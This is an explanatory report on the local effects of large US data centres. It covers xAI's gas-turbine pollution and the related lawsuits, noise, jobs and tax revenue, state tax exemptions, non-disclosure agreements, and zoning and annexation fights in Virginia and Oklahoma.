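At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that average NO2 had risen by only 3 per cent, but peak levels had risen by 79 per cent right around the site and 9 per cent in Boxtown. A neighbourhood's average can barely change while short spikes occur beside the turbines, and two days of testing can easily miss those spikes. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines (512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests*). The permit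 requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

By then xAI was building a larger fleet of turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators decided that turbines on site for less than 12 months were "mobile" sources, exempt from the permits that a power plant needs. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), citing court filings, reports that the fleet grew from 18 turbines in summer 2025 to 57 in June 2026. By July its capacity was about 1.8 GW.

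Regulators required a permit for the permanent plant that will replace the temporary turbines. The Mississippi Free Press reported that hundreds of people came to a hearing in February 2026 to oppose the plant's 41 turbines, and that the state unanimously approved them three weeks later. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides (NOx), neither of which was required for the temporary turbines already running on the site.

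Qiang and colleagues used satellites to compare NO2 around that fleet of turbines in 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years, after subtracting the level over similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. Between April and July, NO2 within 5 kilometres rose by the equivalent of 49 per cent of its earlier average, the most unusual rise among 656 urban locations in the United States. It grew as turbines arrived, and it spread downwind. Nearby power plants and construction work could not explain it.

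The increase fell to half at a distance of about 3.9 kilometres. Of the roughly 116,000 people living in the area with the clearest rise, 76 per cent are Black and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators had no say over the fleet. The nearest recently active official NO2 monitor is 25 kilometres away. Satellites measure the gas through the lower atmosphere, not at street level, so residents were not necessarily breathing 49 per cent more of it. The result is still much stronger evidence of local pollution than anyone had for the first site. The findings probably differ because the fleet was far larger and the methods were different.

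Units without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced 78 per cent of the fleet's electricity and 98 per cent of its nitrogen oxide emissions. Fourteen of the mobile turbines have SCR, so the equipment is practical on a temporary site.

### The lawsuit and the deadlines

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters. The suit alleges that the companies installed and ran 27 turbines in Southaven without air permits, and it seeks penalties of up to $124,400 a day (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, 2026). In May the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines.

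xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and needed no permit, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits of this kind were unconstitutional. The US Justice Department took its side. So did Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who wrote that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", as Mississippi Today reported. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on its Grok model for targeting in an ongoing conflict.

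On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case (Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*), and on 30 October she rejected xAI's. She ruled that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's clean-air plan, which seriously weakens the exemption that allowed them to run. She has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026)).

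Under orders agreed with Mississippi in July and amended in September, xAI could not bring in new turbines after 15 July 2026, and it must remove most of those without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) between March and July 2027. Its permission for the turbines with SCR, which cuts NOx emissions, ends sooner, at the end of 2026. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines still authorised in January 2027 will therefore emit about 16 per cent more NOx per unit of electricity than those authorised in December 2026. Mississippi's order originally let the cleaner turbines stay longer than the others. Requiring xAI to remove the dirtiest turbines first would have been a simple improvement.

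### Putting a price on health damage

To estimate health costs, researchers calculate the emissions, model where the wind carries them, use medical studies to estimate the extra illness and deaths, and give each outcome a dollar value. Han, Wu and colleagues did this for the whole country in a paper first released in December 2024 as *The Unpaid Toll*. They used COBRA, a simplified EPA model, and assigned data centres a share of each region's power-plant pollution equal to their share of its electricity use. For backup generators, they assumed emissions of 10 per cent of the permitted amounts.

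If demand grows fast, data centres will cause an estimated 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2028, at a total cost of more than $20 billion. That is about 3.4 cents for each kilowatt-hour they would use. The cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average, and some badly affected places have few data centres but are downwind of others.

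The estimate is useful for its rough size, but it has weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The model's emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018. The estimate also shares out existing pollution, which does not show how much new data centres add. The true figure could be higher if they keep coal plants open, or lower if new demand brings cleaner plants. Most of the estimated cost is the value that economists put on avoiding a death, so a different value would change the total a great deal. Opponents sometimes overstate the result. AI Now warns in its guide of 600,000 additional "asthma cases", which readers could easily take to mean new diagnoses, but the researchers counted cases of symptoms.

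For the Southaven fleet, Qiang and colleagues estimate 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Using a different medical study for the link between particles and deaths raises the estimate to 8.5. About 82 per cent of the deaths would occur outside Mississippi, and half more than about 150 kilometres away. The figures leave out asthma and other direct effects of NO2, which would mostly affect people living nearby. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, commissioned an earlier study from a consultancy, which put the damage from the permanent plant at $30 million to $44 million a year (*New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution*, 2026). The two totals are hard to compare because the permanent plant will have much lower NOx limits and the consultancy counted illness as well as deaths.

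When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and direct particle emissions, the fleet did about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, because the grid still burns coal. With SCR, the fleet would do less damage than the grid. If a turbine stays for one or two years, SCR costs more than the health damage it prevents, but over a new turbine's 30-year life it prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. If a state counts only the damage inside its own borders, SCR never prevents enough to justify its cost.

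### Why decibel limits miss the hum

Neighbours of data centres usually complain about a constant hum, not occasional loud noise. It comes from transformers, which hum at about 120 hertz (Hz) on the North American grid, and from cooling fans. A fan's main tone depends on how often its blades pass a fixed point, so a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute produces a low note of 118 Hz.

Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, written dB(A), which give less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. At 125 Hz the reduction is about 16 decibels, so a steady hum of 60 decibels registers as 44 dB(A), well within a limit of 55. C-weighted decibels, dB(C), make almost no reduction at that frequency. Low-pitched sound also travels further, bends around barriers and passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, so a data centre can comply with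 a dB(A) limit and still keep people awake.

Noise measurements near American sites are poor. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, found no peer-reviewed study that used properly calibrated equipment to measure noise from a named hyperscale centre. Much of the American evidence comes from residents' own meters, officials and news reports.

| Site | Reported sound level | What neighbours or analysts reported |
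|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Great Oak, Virginia | About 58–65 dB(A), then 48–55 after new fans | Tones at 70–140 Hz |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51–53 dB(A) at a property line, limit 55 | Hum and vibration; gas turbines run continuously |
| xAI, Southaven, Mississippi | 39–70 dB(A) in the mayor's readings | High-pitched whine and low rumble |

The recommended limit for average night-time road noise is 45 decibels, and reported levels around data centres range from 40 to 59, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). A single evening reading is not a night-time average, so these figures suggest a problem but don't prove one. Most of the recorded sites are also places where people complained, so quiet centres may be common. Bray and Dominici found no study of health effects among people who live near data centres. Research on other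 low-frequency noise links it fairly consistently to annoyance and less firmly to poor sleep.

How far the noise carries is equally uncertain. At a Microsoft centre near Sydney, consultants measured an enclosed diesel generator at 75 to 77 dB(A) from 1 metre and 52 to 58 dB(A) from 20 to 60 metres. At the nearest homes, they could not separate the centre's noise from traffic and other industry. The Southaven plant uses continuous turbines. It is about half a mile from homes, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Neighbours who sued over its noise in June 2026 say the affected area has more than 10,000 people, according to the Mississippi Free Press. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims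 Are 'Flawed'*).

Engineers can reduce the noise, but it can be expensive. The new fans at Great Oak cost about $30 million, according to a community estimate, and cut the noise by roughly 10 dB(A). Residents still recorded low tones afterwards, with average levels of 60 to 63 dB(C), and Prince William County has since moved towards noise limits that include low frequencies. Cooling the chips directly with liquid should also reduce noise, because the building needs to move much less air, but nobody has yet compared the noise of similar centres with different cooling systems.

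## What does a town gain from a data centre, and what does it give up?

A town that hosts a data centre gets tax revenue and a short burst of construction work, but few permanent jobs, in return for the noise and the demand on its water. How much revenue it keeps depends largely on its own tax rates and on how often the operator buys new servers.

### Land and jobs

The first large payment goes to the landowner, so the town gains from the sale only if it owns the site or taxes the transfer. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed an 827-acre farm property for a proposed data centre because it expected tax revenue later. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it’s reshaping the political landscape* reported that the city manager thought the project could overtake Walmart as the biggest local taxpayer. Neighbours who had moved there for the ranches faced living beside an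 industrial site.

A data centre provides the most jobs while it is being built. Companies told Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), that about 1,500 people work on a typical 250,000-square-foot building at the height of construction, which lasts 12 to 18 months. Once it is finished, about 50 people work there full-time, half of them contractors (*Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024).

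JLARC estimates that the industry supports about 59,000 construction jobs and 15,000 operations jobs across Virginia, counting suppliers. Construction crews in Northern Virginia can move from one site to the next for years, but in a town with a single project, the construction work ends when the building opens.

### Comparing places with and without data centres

Companies build data centres in places with power, land and fibre-optic cable, and many of those places were already growing. Simply comparing them with places that have no data centre would count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the data centre.

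Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, by the Georgia Tech business researchers Yue and Zeng (2026), compares counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, uses 52 cancelled projects as its comparison, since companies had chosen those sites too. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* compares counties in Texas. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, by Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), uses counties' distance to long-haul fibre and their share of urban graduates in 1980 to predict where data centres would grow. It combines these with the industry's growth abroad, which no American county could influence.

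| Study | Jobs | Wages and house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Up 4.1% in metropolitan counties, negligible in less populous ones | Wages up 5.5% in metropolitan counties |
| Bahar and Wright | Roughly 100–200 in a typical county | Wages unchanged, house prices up 2–5% |
| Hicks | No significant net gain in the information sector; about 195 building-construction jobs per opening | – |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Up 3.9% for each 2.7-fold rise in data-centre revenue | Wages up 5.9%; house prices up by an extra 17.7% of their 1995 level |

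These results are far apart. In a metropolitan county with 200,000 workers, a 4.1 per cent gain is 8,200 jobs, more than 160 times the staff of a typical building. Work for suppliers, public spending from the new taxes and the arrival of more data centres after the first could explain some of the difference. But Bahar and Wright found that data-centre counties were growing faster than others before the centres arrived, so the larger estimates may include some of that earlier growth.

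The estimate of 100 to 200 jobs is easier to believe, though the comparison group is only 52 cancelled projects. Companies may have cancelled some of them because the local economy was weakening, which would make even this estimate too high.

Alvarez and colleagues' first estimate of the gain in total jobs fell to 2.6 per cent and lost statistical significance when they compared counties within the same state. Places with many graduates in 1980 also did well later for reasons unrelated to data centres. In a revised version, they replaced the 1980 graduate measure with the terrain along fibre routes and the points where a building can connect to them. They still found gains in jobs and wages, along with higher house prices and more water use.

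The studies mostly cover smaller, older data centres, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to a gigawatt campus. Yue and Zeng's result for less populous counties is still a warning, because developers now propose many of the largest projects there.

Higher house prices help owners but hurt renters and first-time buyers. The price increases are also county averages, so a house beside a noisy cooling plant could lose value while the average rises. None of the four studies measured whether this happens.

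### Taxes on buildings and servers

The owner of a data centre usually pays property tax on the building and, in many states, on the servers too. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centres, assesses them at an average of $858 per square foot. That is more than three times the figure for general commercial buildings, according to *Workloads Watts Where They Land* by Buddy Rizer (2025), the county's economic development director. At that value, a 250,000-square-foot building would be worth about $214 million, and its owner would owe about $1.7 million a year at the county's rate of $0.805 per $100.

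The servers can bring in much more tax. Loudoun taxes them at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Suppose the servers cost $400 million, and the county assesses them at 50 per cent of that cost in the first year, falling by 10 points a year to 10 per cent in the fifth. The owner would pay $8.3 million in the first year and $24.9 million over five years.

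Many places give up part of this money through abatements, which reduce or waive a company's local taxes, often for years. JLARC found that some Virginia localities have sharply cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centres. At 50 cents per $100, the same servers would bring in only $3 million over five years. A developer's announcement of a billion-dollar investment is therefore a poor guide to what a town will collect. Among five Virginia localities with fairly mature markets, the share of local revenue from data centres ranged from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent.

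Data centres now provide a higher share of Loudoun County's general fund, 38 per cent according to Rizer, while occupying less than 3 per cent of its land. The county expected $1.3 billion from them in 2026, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Neighbouring Prince William County collected $293.7 million from data centres for 2024, 77 per cent more than the year before, with buildings and equipment each contributing about half (*2024 Data Center Revenue Report*, Prince William County, 2025).

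Loudoun cut its property tax rate from $1.285 per $100 in 2012 to $0.805. The Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative* reported Rizer's claim that this saves the average homeowner about $3,800 a year. The whole cut would save that much on a home worth about $790,000, so Rizer seems to credit data centres with all of it. But rising house values also let a county lower its rate without losing revenue. The average homeowner's bill was due to rise by $141 in 2026 even though the rate stayed the same.

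### What the town has to spend

Construction traffic wears out roads, and a large centre can force a water utility to expand, though some developers pay for the work. The fire service may need equipment and training for battery and diesel fires. The Georgia state auditor's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (DOAA, 2025) cites a warning from University of Georgia researchers that fast growth could strain local water and sewer systems in the short term.

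Finished data centres cost a county little to serve. Loudoun County says it collects about $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services for them, according to Columbia Gorge News. But Loudoun has high tax rates and decades of experience with data centres. A small town may have to pay for a water main or a fire engine before the first tax payment arrives.

### Why the revenue is uneven

Servers lose value within a few years, so the tax on them falls quickly unless the operator replaces them. An operator that replaced a fifth of the $400 million of servers every year would pay a steady $5 million a year in equipment tax. If it bought no servers for one year, the payment would fall to about $3.7 million.

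Loudoun County, Virginia, overestimated its revenue one year because data-centre operators upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to problems with the grid. Its estimate for the next year was too low. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reported that officials were considering a reserve of more than $70 million. That is about 5 per cent of the $1.3 billion expected in 2026, so it would cover a small shortfall for one year but not a lasting decline.

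Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) puts data centres' share of the county's local taxes at 45 per cent. A lasting decline in this revenue is possible, because the county has relied on new centres to make up for the falling value of old ones, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). If residents stop new projects, revenue will eventually fall. A local group recommends that the county use "excess" data-centre revenue to borrow less, so that its dependence doesn't grow. Spending the money on roads and school buildings is safer than hiring staff, whom the county must pay every year.

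### What the state gives up

Most states let data centres buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. At Northern Virginia's 6 per cent rate, the exemption on $400 million of servers is worth $24 million, almost as much as Loudoun would collect in equipment tax on them over five years. The county gets the equipment tax, while most of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state.

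Virginia's tax exemption for data centres was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year and an estimated $1.6 billion in 2025. Five companies received 82 per cent of the benefit in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*. Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies, warned in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) that such exemptions were endangering state budgets. The group later found that 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to them (Hardy, 2026, *Several States Didn’t Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says*).

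States have also badly underestimated the cost. Texas expected to give up about $130 million in 2025 but gave up more than $1 billion, according to AJC's *Data Surge* (2026). Georgia raised its estimate for the 2026 financial year by 664 per cent to $2.5 billion, according to Good Jobs First figures in AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*.

Supporters reject the word "subsidy". The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so data centres get ordinary treatment. Many economists would agree that sales tax should fall on final consumers, because a tax on equipment ends up hidden in the price of whatever the business sells. But states generally tax the computers ordinary offices buy, so the exemption treats a data centre like a factory rather than an office.

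The exemption costs a state nothing if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Data-centre companies told JLARC that it was an important factor in where they build, though they have an interest in keeping it. Bahar and Wright found that incentives equalled about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centres, where power, land and fibre mattered more, and 62 per cent in counties where landlords build centres and rent out the space. Incentives may therefore matter most for the centres that bring the fewest jobs. If only one state ended its exemption, it could still lose some projects to its neighbours.

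Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, and the dispute held up the state budget. Lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kWh on data centres' electricity from July 2026 to June 2028. The state will refund anything above $600 million a year, according to a 2026 George Mason University brief, so the tax can recover well under half of what the exemption cost in 2025. By 15 December, a group of legislators is due to recommend further ways to raise money from the industry, The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* reported.

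### How a school formula takes some of it back

States often give less school aid to places with more taxable wealth. Virginia uses a "local composite index", which compares a locality's property values, incomes and retail sales with the state average. A locality at the average has an index of 0.45, so it pays 45 per cent of the basic cost of its schools and the state pays the rest.

Property values carry half the weight in the index. If new data centres lifted an average county's property values to 20 per cent above the state average, its index would rise by 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.045. If the county's basic school cost were $100 million, the state would cut its aid by $4.5 million a year. If the buildings brought in $12 million in property tax, the county would gain $7.5 million after the cut in aid.

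The index does not count servers, so a county keeps all the tax on them. A 2026 bill would have required officials to count all local data-centre revenue in it, but the bill failed in the House of Delegates in February (LegiList, *HB 1101*, 2026). Sharing the money more widely would be fair in one respect, since taxpayers across Virginia pay for the exemption.

### The Foxconn precedent

Opponents of data centres often cite Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin. In 2017 the electronics maker promised 13,000 jobs at a new screen plant, and the state offered up to $3 billion in tax credits. The project has produced about 1,100 jobs, many of them not the manufacturing jobs the company had promised, according to Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash*.

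Wisconsin had tied most of Foxconn's tax credits to hiring and investment, and it later cut the maximum sharply. The village of Mount Pleasant was worse placed because it had already borrowed to buy land and build roads. Microsoft has since built a data centre on part of the site. Foxconn is an imperfect comparison, since data-centre developers mainly offer tax revenue rather than jobs. But the case still gives towns good reason to make developers pay for infrastructure in advance, and to grant tax breaks only after developers deliver what they promised.

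### Community benefits agreements

Residents can also bargain for themselves through a community benefits agreement, a contract between a developer and local groups such as neighbourhood associations and unions. The developer might promise local hiring, money for parks or limits on noise, and the groups usually agree to support the project or stop opposing it. In general, only those who signed the contract can enforce it in court, but a town can copy the promises into its own agreement with the developer so that it can enforce them too.

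The best-known success is from Los Angeles, where in 2001 the developers of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena signed an agreement with a coalition of more than 30 groups. The developers promised affordable housing, park funding and a local hiring programme, and set a goal that 70 per cent of the jobs would pay a living wage. The terms also went into their agreement with the city, and they carried out most of them.

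Atlantic Yards, an arena and housing project in Brooklyn, went badly. Its developer signed an agreement with eight groups in 2005, gave money to some of them, and never hired the independent monitor that the agreement required.

Neither project was a data centre, for which a good agreement would look different. Local hiring matters less when only 50 people work in the building. A minimum annual payment would be more useful, because it would protect the town when the servers lose value. Residents need to sign before the town approves the project, since the developer has little reason to bargain afterwards. Signing that early is hard if the company's name is still secret.

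### The case for data centres as taxpayers

Towns need revenue, and most other ways of raising it are also disruptive. New homes bring children who need school places, and Loudoun struggled to provide services when it was gaining about 1,000 residents a month. Warehouses bring lorries all day. A finished data centre employs few people and adds no children to local schools. According to JLARC, most of Virginia's centres use no more water than a large office building, and a large majority cause no noise complaints. Dominic Pino, a Washington Post opinion writer quoted in Gizmodo, called data centres the "cleanest, least invasive large-scale industrial buildout" the country has seen.

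This is a good argument for a centre that runs on grid power, uses little water, sits well away from homes and pays full tax on its servers, but a much weaker one for a site with dozens of gas turbines or in a town that has waived most of the tax. A third of Virginia's data centres are near homes, often because officials zoned the land badly or granted exceptions.

Some residents would rather pay more tax than have more data centres. At a county open house in Loudoun, Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher on a fixed income, told Marketplace that she would accept up to $1,500 a year in extra property tax if it stopped them. That is less than half of what Rizer says data centres save the average homeowner.

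## How is a data centre approved, and when do residents find out?

In the United States, the city or county usually decides whether a developer can put a data centre on a particular site. Developers often plan a project for a year or more before they apply for approval, and most of their agreements with landowners, utilities and officials during that time are private. Residents can still object when they hear of the project, but by then the developer may have the land, a power supply and the mayor's support.

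### From the land option to the building permit

Procedures differ between states, but a project that needs new zoning usually goes through these steps.

| Step | What residents can find out | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys options on land | At most the name of a shell company | Everything, including the site |
| Developer asks the utility for power | Usually nothing | Everything, though a site with power is harder to give up |
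| Officials sign non-disclosure agreements | Often nothing | Size, design and tax terms, in private talks |
| Landowner applies for annexation or rezoning | The application, sometimes under a code name | The council can refuse |
| Planning staff write a report | Their advice, often only days before the hearing | Conditions on noise, height and distance from homes |
| City or county advertises the hearing | The date and the subject | Residents can organise |
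| Hearing | Most of the plan | The council can refuse, delay or add conditions |
| Vote | The final terms | A court can overturn the decision |
| Building permits | Drawings and inspection records | Little beyond compliance with building rules |

An option gives a developer the right to buy land at an agreed price by a certain date, so the developer can drop a bad site cheaply. Many developers sign through a shell company, which hides the real buyer. Helio Capital, a company formed in 2024, owned the land for a planned Google campus in Botetourt County, Virginia, according to Virginia Business. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that Meta used a front company called Jimnist LLC in Minnesota, and that one of its representatives emailed a university as "Ken Confidential". The city approved the rezoning without telling the public that the project was a data centre.

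A grid connection makes a site much more valuable. According to Levy's Associated Press report, *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (2026), some developers who fear losing a zoning fight are thinking of selling their sites once they have secured power. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials knew about a proposed campus for a year before residents did. The city did not release the emails showing this until an environmental group filed a records request. Documents showing the project's size came out days before a rezoning vote.

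Power contracts can stay secret even after regulators approve them. In November 2026, three Republican legislators asked Oklahoma's Supreme Court to overturn the approval of a contract between the utility OG&E and a Google subsidiary, according to Focal News' *Oklahoma Lawmakers Sue Over Secret Google Data Center Power Deal* (2026). They objected that the contract's terms were secret and that ratepayers had no chance to intervene.

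Councils sometimes commit to a data centre before anyone applies to rezone the site. In May 2025 the council in Claremore, Oklahoma, approved an agreement with a developer's shell company to buy equipment and signed a utility agreement to power the site. The Frontier, a nonprofit newsroom in Oklahoma, found that nothing on the agenda indicated the project was a data centre. The public learned of the plans about seven months later.

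### Projects that need no vote

If the zoning already allows a data centre, known as a by-right use, the developer can skip the application, the hearing and the vote. Planning staff check the drawings against the rules and issue the permits. This makes the outcome predictable for landowners, but neighbours may first hear of the project when construction starts.

Opponents can then argue only that staff misread the rules. In Birmingham, Alabama, two people sued in 2026 over a zoning director's decision about a data centre for the AI cloud company Nebius. The Circuit Court of Jefferson County found an exception to the rule that plaintiffs must first use up the city's own appeals. Most people would struggle to bring such a case, because they would have to notice a decision that nobody had to advertise.

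Land outside any city may have very little zoning. The Frontier's *This rural Oklahoma town doesn’t want a data center* (2026) describes town officials who were considering annexing a site outside their limits so they could control the project. Developers can also use annexation to move a project into a city with fewer rules. Linn County, Iowa, approved rules on water use and economic incentives for data centres in February 2026. Two weeks later, according to Politico's *Data centers’ new tool* (Skibell and Wittenberg, 2026), Google ended its talks with the county and said it would ask Palo, a neighbouring city with fewer rules, to annex the land.

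### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information secret. Some NDAs cover only trade secrets and financial or technical details. In Coweta, Oklahoma, the mayor and vice-mayor signed a much broader one in September 2025, promising not to reveal that talks were taking place or that the agreement existed. Five days later the council voted to annex part of the site without mentioning the data centre. Emails obtained by The Frontier show that developers in Coweta and Claremore also briefed members of public boards one or two at a time, which avoided the quorum that would have required a public meeting.

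Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are common. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found through records requests that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed them, according to Development Docket's *Prince William County Declines to Appeal Digital Gateway Court Loss* (2026). An investigation published by WPR found that Wisconsin officials signed them for four of seven major projects. NBC reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found NDAs in most of them, Dobberstein reports. Reporters tend to look into projects that are already controversial, so the Virginia figure is probably the best guide to how common NDAs are.

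Companies want secrecy mainly to keep their plans from competitors and to avoid driving up land prices. A farmer who learns that Google needs one particular field can ask for far more money. Claremore's city manager, John Feary, told Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma’s NDA debate, explained* (2026) that the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A had also asked for secrecy while it looked for a location. The report's headline quotes the opposite view: "Where you want to put your data center is not a trade secret."

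The land-price argument for secrecy weakens once the developer holds options at fixed prices, because sellers can no longer raise them. After that, secrecy protects the developer only if it still needs more land. The argument also doesn't justify officials hiding a project's water use. In Botetourt County, the water authority blacked out Google's expected use in its contracts. After the founder of a local news site sued, a judge ordered the authority to release the figures, as The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret* recounts.

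Some NDAs may not be binding. Reginald Armor, a prosecutor in Wagoner County, Oklahoma, advised that individual commissioners could not sign contracts on the county's behalf and that such agreements conflicted with the state's open-records and open-meetings laws. No county official signed one after his memo. But an official who believes an NDA is binding will probably keep quiet anyway. In north-west Louisiana, a resident asked her mayor and state legislators about a rumoured project, a $12 billion Amazon development, and got no answer because all of them had signed NDAs, according to Type Investigations (2026).

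There are few limits so far on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) about data-centre projects. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned them at the agencies he oversees, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The ban probably leaves townships free to sign them. Legislators in Michigan, Kentucky, Ohio and Oklahoma have introduced bills to limit NDAs. The Oklahoma bill died in committee without a hearing, and its sponsor said legislative leaders were afraid of driving businesses away.

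### The Digital Gateway in Virginia

The Digital Gateway would have put about 22 million square feet of data centres on 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield in Prince William County. County officials expected it to raise $400 million a year in tax, more than all the county's data centres together paid for 2024.

Residents knew about this project for years. Landowners who wanted to sell to developers approached members of the county board in late 2020. In November 2022, after an all-night hearing, the board amended its comprehensive plan, the county's long-term guide to land use. In December 2023 it voted four to three, with one abstention, to approve the rezonings that the developers, QTS and Compass, needed. The American Battlefield Trust, which sued to stop the project, says planning staff had recommended against it and two of its supporters on the board were about to leave office.

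The county lost in court because of its newspaper advertisements. The clerk missed the deadline to confirm a notice with The Washington Post, so the county ran three replacements on 2, 5 and 9 December. That schedule broke a state rule requiring six days between notices and a five-day rule in the county's own ordinance. Residents also could not read the proposed ordinances until 7 December. Advertising again would have delayed the vote, which might then have fallen to the new board.

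A circuit judge struck down the rezonings in August 2025, and on 31 March 2026 a unanimous appeals court agreed that they had been void from the start. The county argued that many residents had come to the hearing anyway, but Judge Stuart Raphael rejected that argument in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (2026). He wrote that the decision was "not influenced by the vibrant public debate surrounding data-center development" (The Washington Times, 2026).

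The same court had ruled against the residents eight months earlier. They had claimed that the board broke the law in 2022 by not listening to public comments before it amended the plan. The judges accepted that the residents could sue but rejected the claim, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors* (2025). A Virginia board can therefore lose a project because it advertised a hearing badly, but apparently not because it ignored what people said there.

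The county had spent at least $1.6 million on its defence and decided in April not to appeal. Compass gave up its part of the project, and QTS withdrew its own appeal in July, which ended the development. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) notes that the 2022 amendment is still in force, so another developer could apply to rezone the same land.

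### Sand Springs, Oklahoma

Sand Springs, a city of nearly 20,000 people near Tulsa, annexed 827 acres of ranch land in neighbouring Osage County in June 2025. The owners had asked for the annexation, and the law did not require the city to tell their neighbours. City manager Mike Carter told The Frontier that the city knew of no definite plans at the time, though a developer had said it hoped to attract a data centre.

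Carter signed a confidentiality agreement with Google on 8 October, four months after the annexation, according to The Frontier's list of such deals. The public learned of the data centre on 10 November, and in January 2026 the developer named Google as the likely user. The agreement therefore cannot explain why the city chose not to mention the developer's hopes in June.

Annexation lets the city collect a 2 per cent fee on the site's electricity, which it expects to raise $100 million over 25 years. It also gives the council control of land whose nearest neighbours cannot vote in city elections. Mayor Jim Spoon told the Tulsa Flyer (2026), "They don't have an elected official representing them." Those neighbours do elect a county commissioner, Steve Talburt, but he said the city "went around us". More than 300 people came to a meeting in January, and on 3 February the council approved the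 rezoning six to one.

Protect Sand Springs Alliance, a residents' group, has since challenged the annexation in court. The annexation depends on a narrow strip of land that the city annexed in 1966 to connect itself to the ranch. In October the state's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, asked to join the case. He argues that the strip serves only to make that connection and that Oklahoma law forbids such strips (Allen, 2026, *Drummond seeks to join Sand Springs data center annexation fight*). The city replies that the strip also protected it from encroachment by neighbouring towns and that the time to challenge it has passed. The court is scheduled to hear the city's motion to dismiss on 22 December.

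A conservation group, Land Legacy, has a separate claim. In 2013 the owners agreed to permanent limits on building across 270 acres of the ranch, in return for a tax deduction of about $3.8 million. The group's director told The Frontier that the protected land forms a ring that no road can cross (*'David against an army of Goliaths'*, 2026). Google has already bought the land, but if the court accepts the claim, the agreement could stop the project even if the annexation and rezoning were lawful.

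### Suing over the procedure

Courts generally let elected officials decide whether a project is a good idea, so opponents look for a rule that officials broke. They can claim that notice came late, an annexation was improper, officials met in secret or the environmental review was inadequate. In November 2026 a judge stopped construction of Google's Botetourt County campus and ordered a public hearing after a resident sued under open-meetings and open-records laws (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*).

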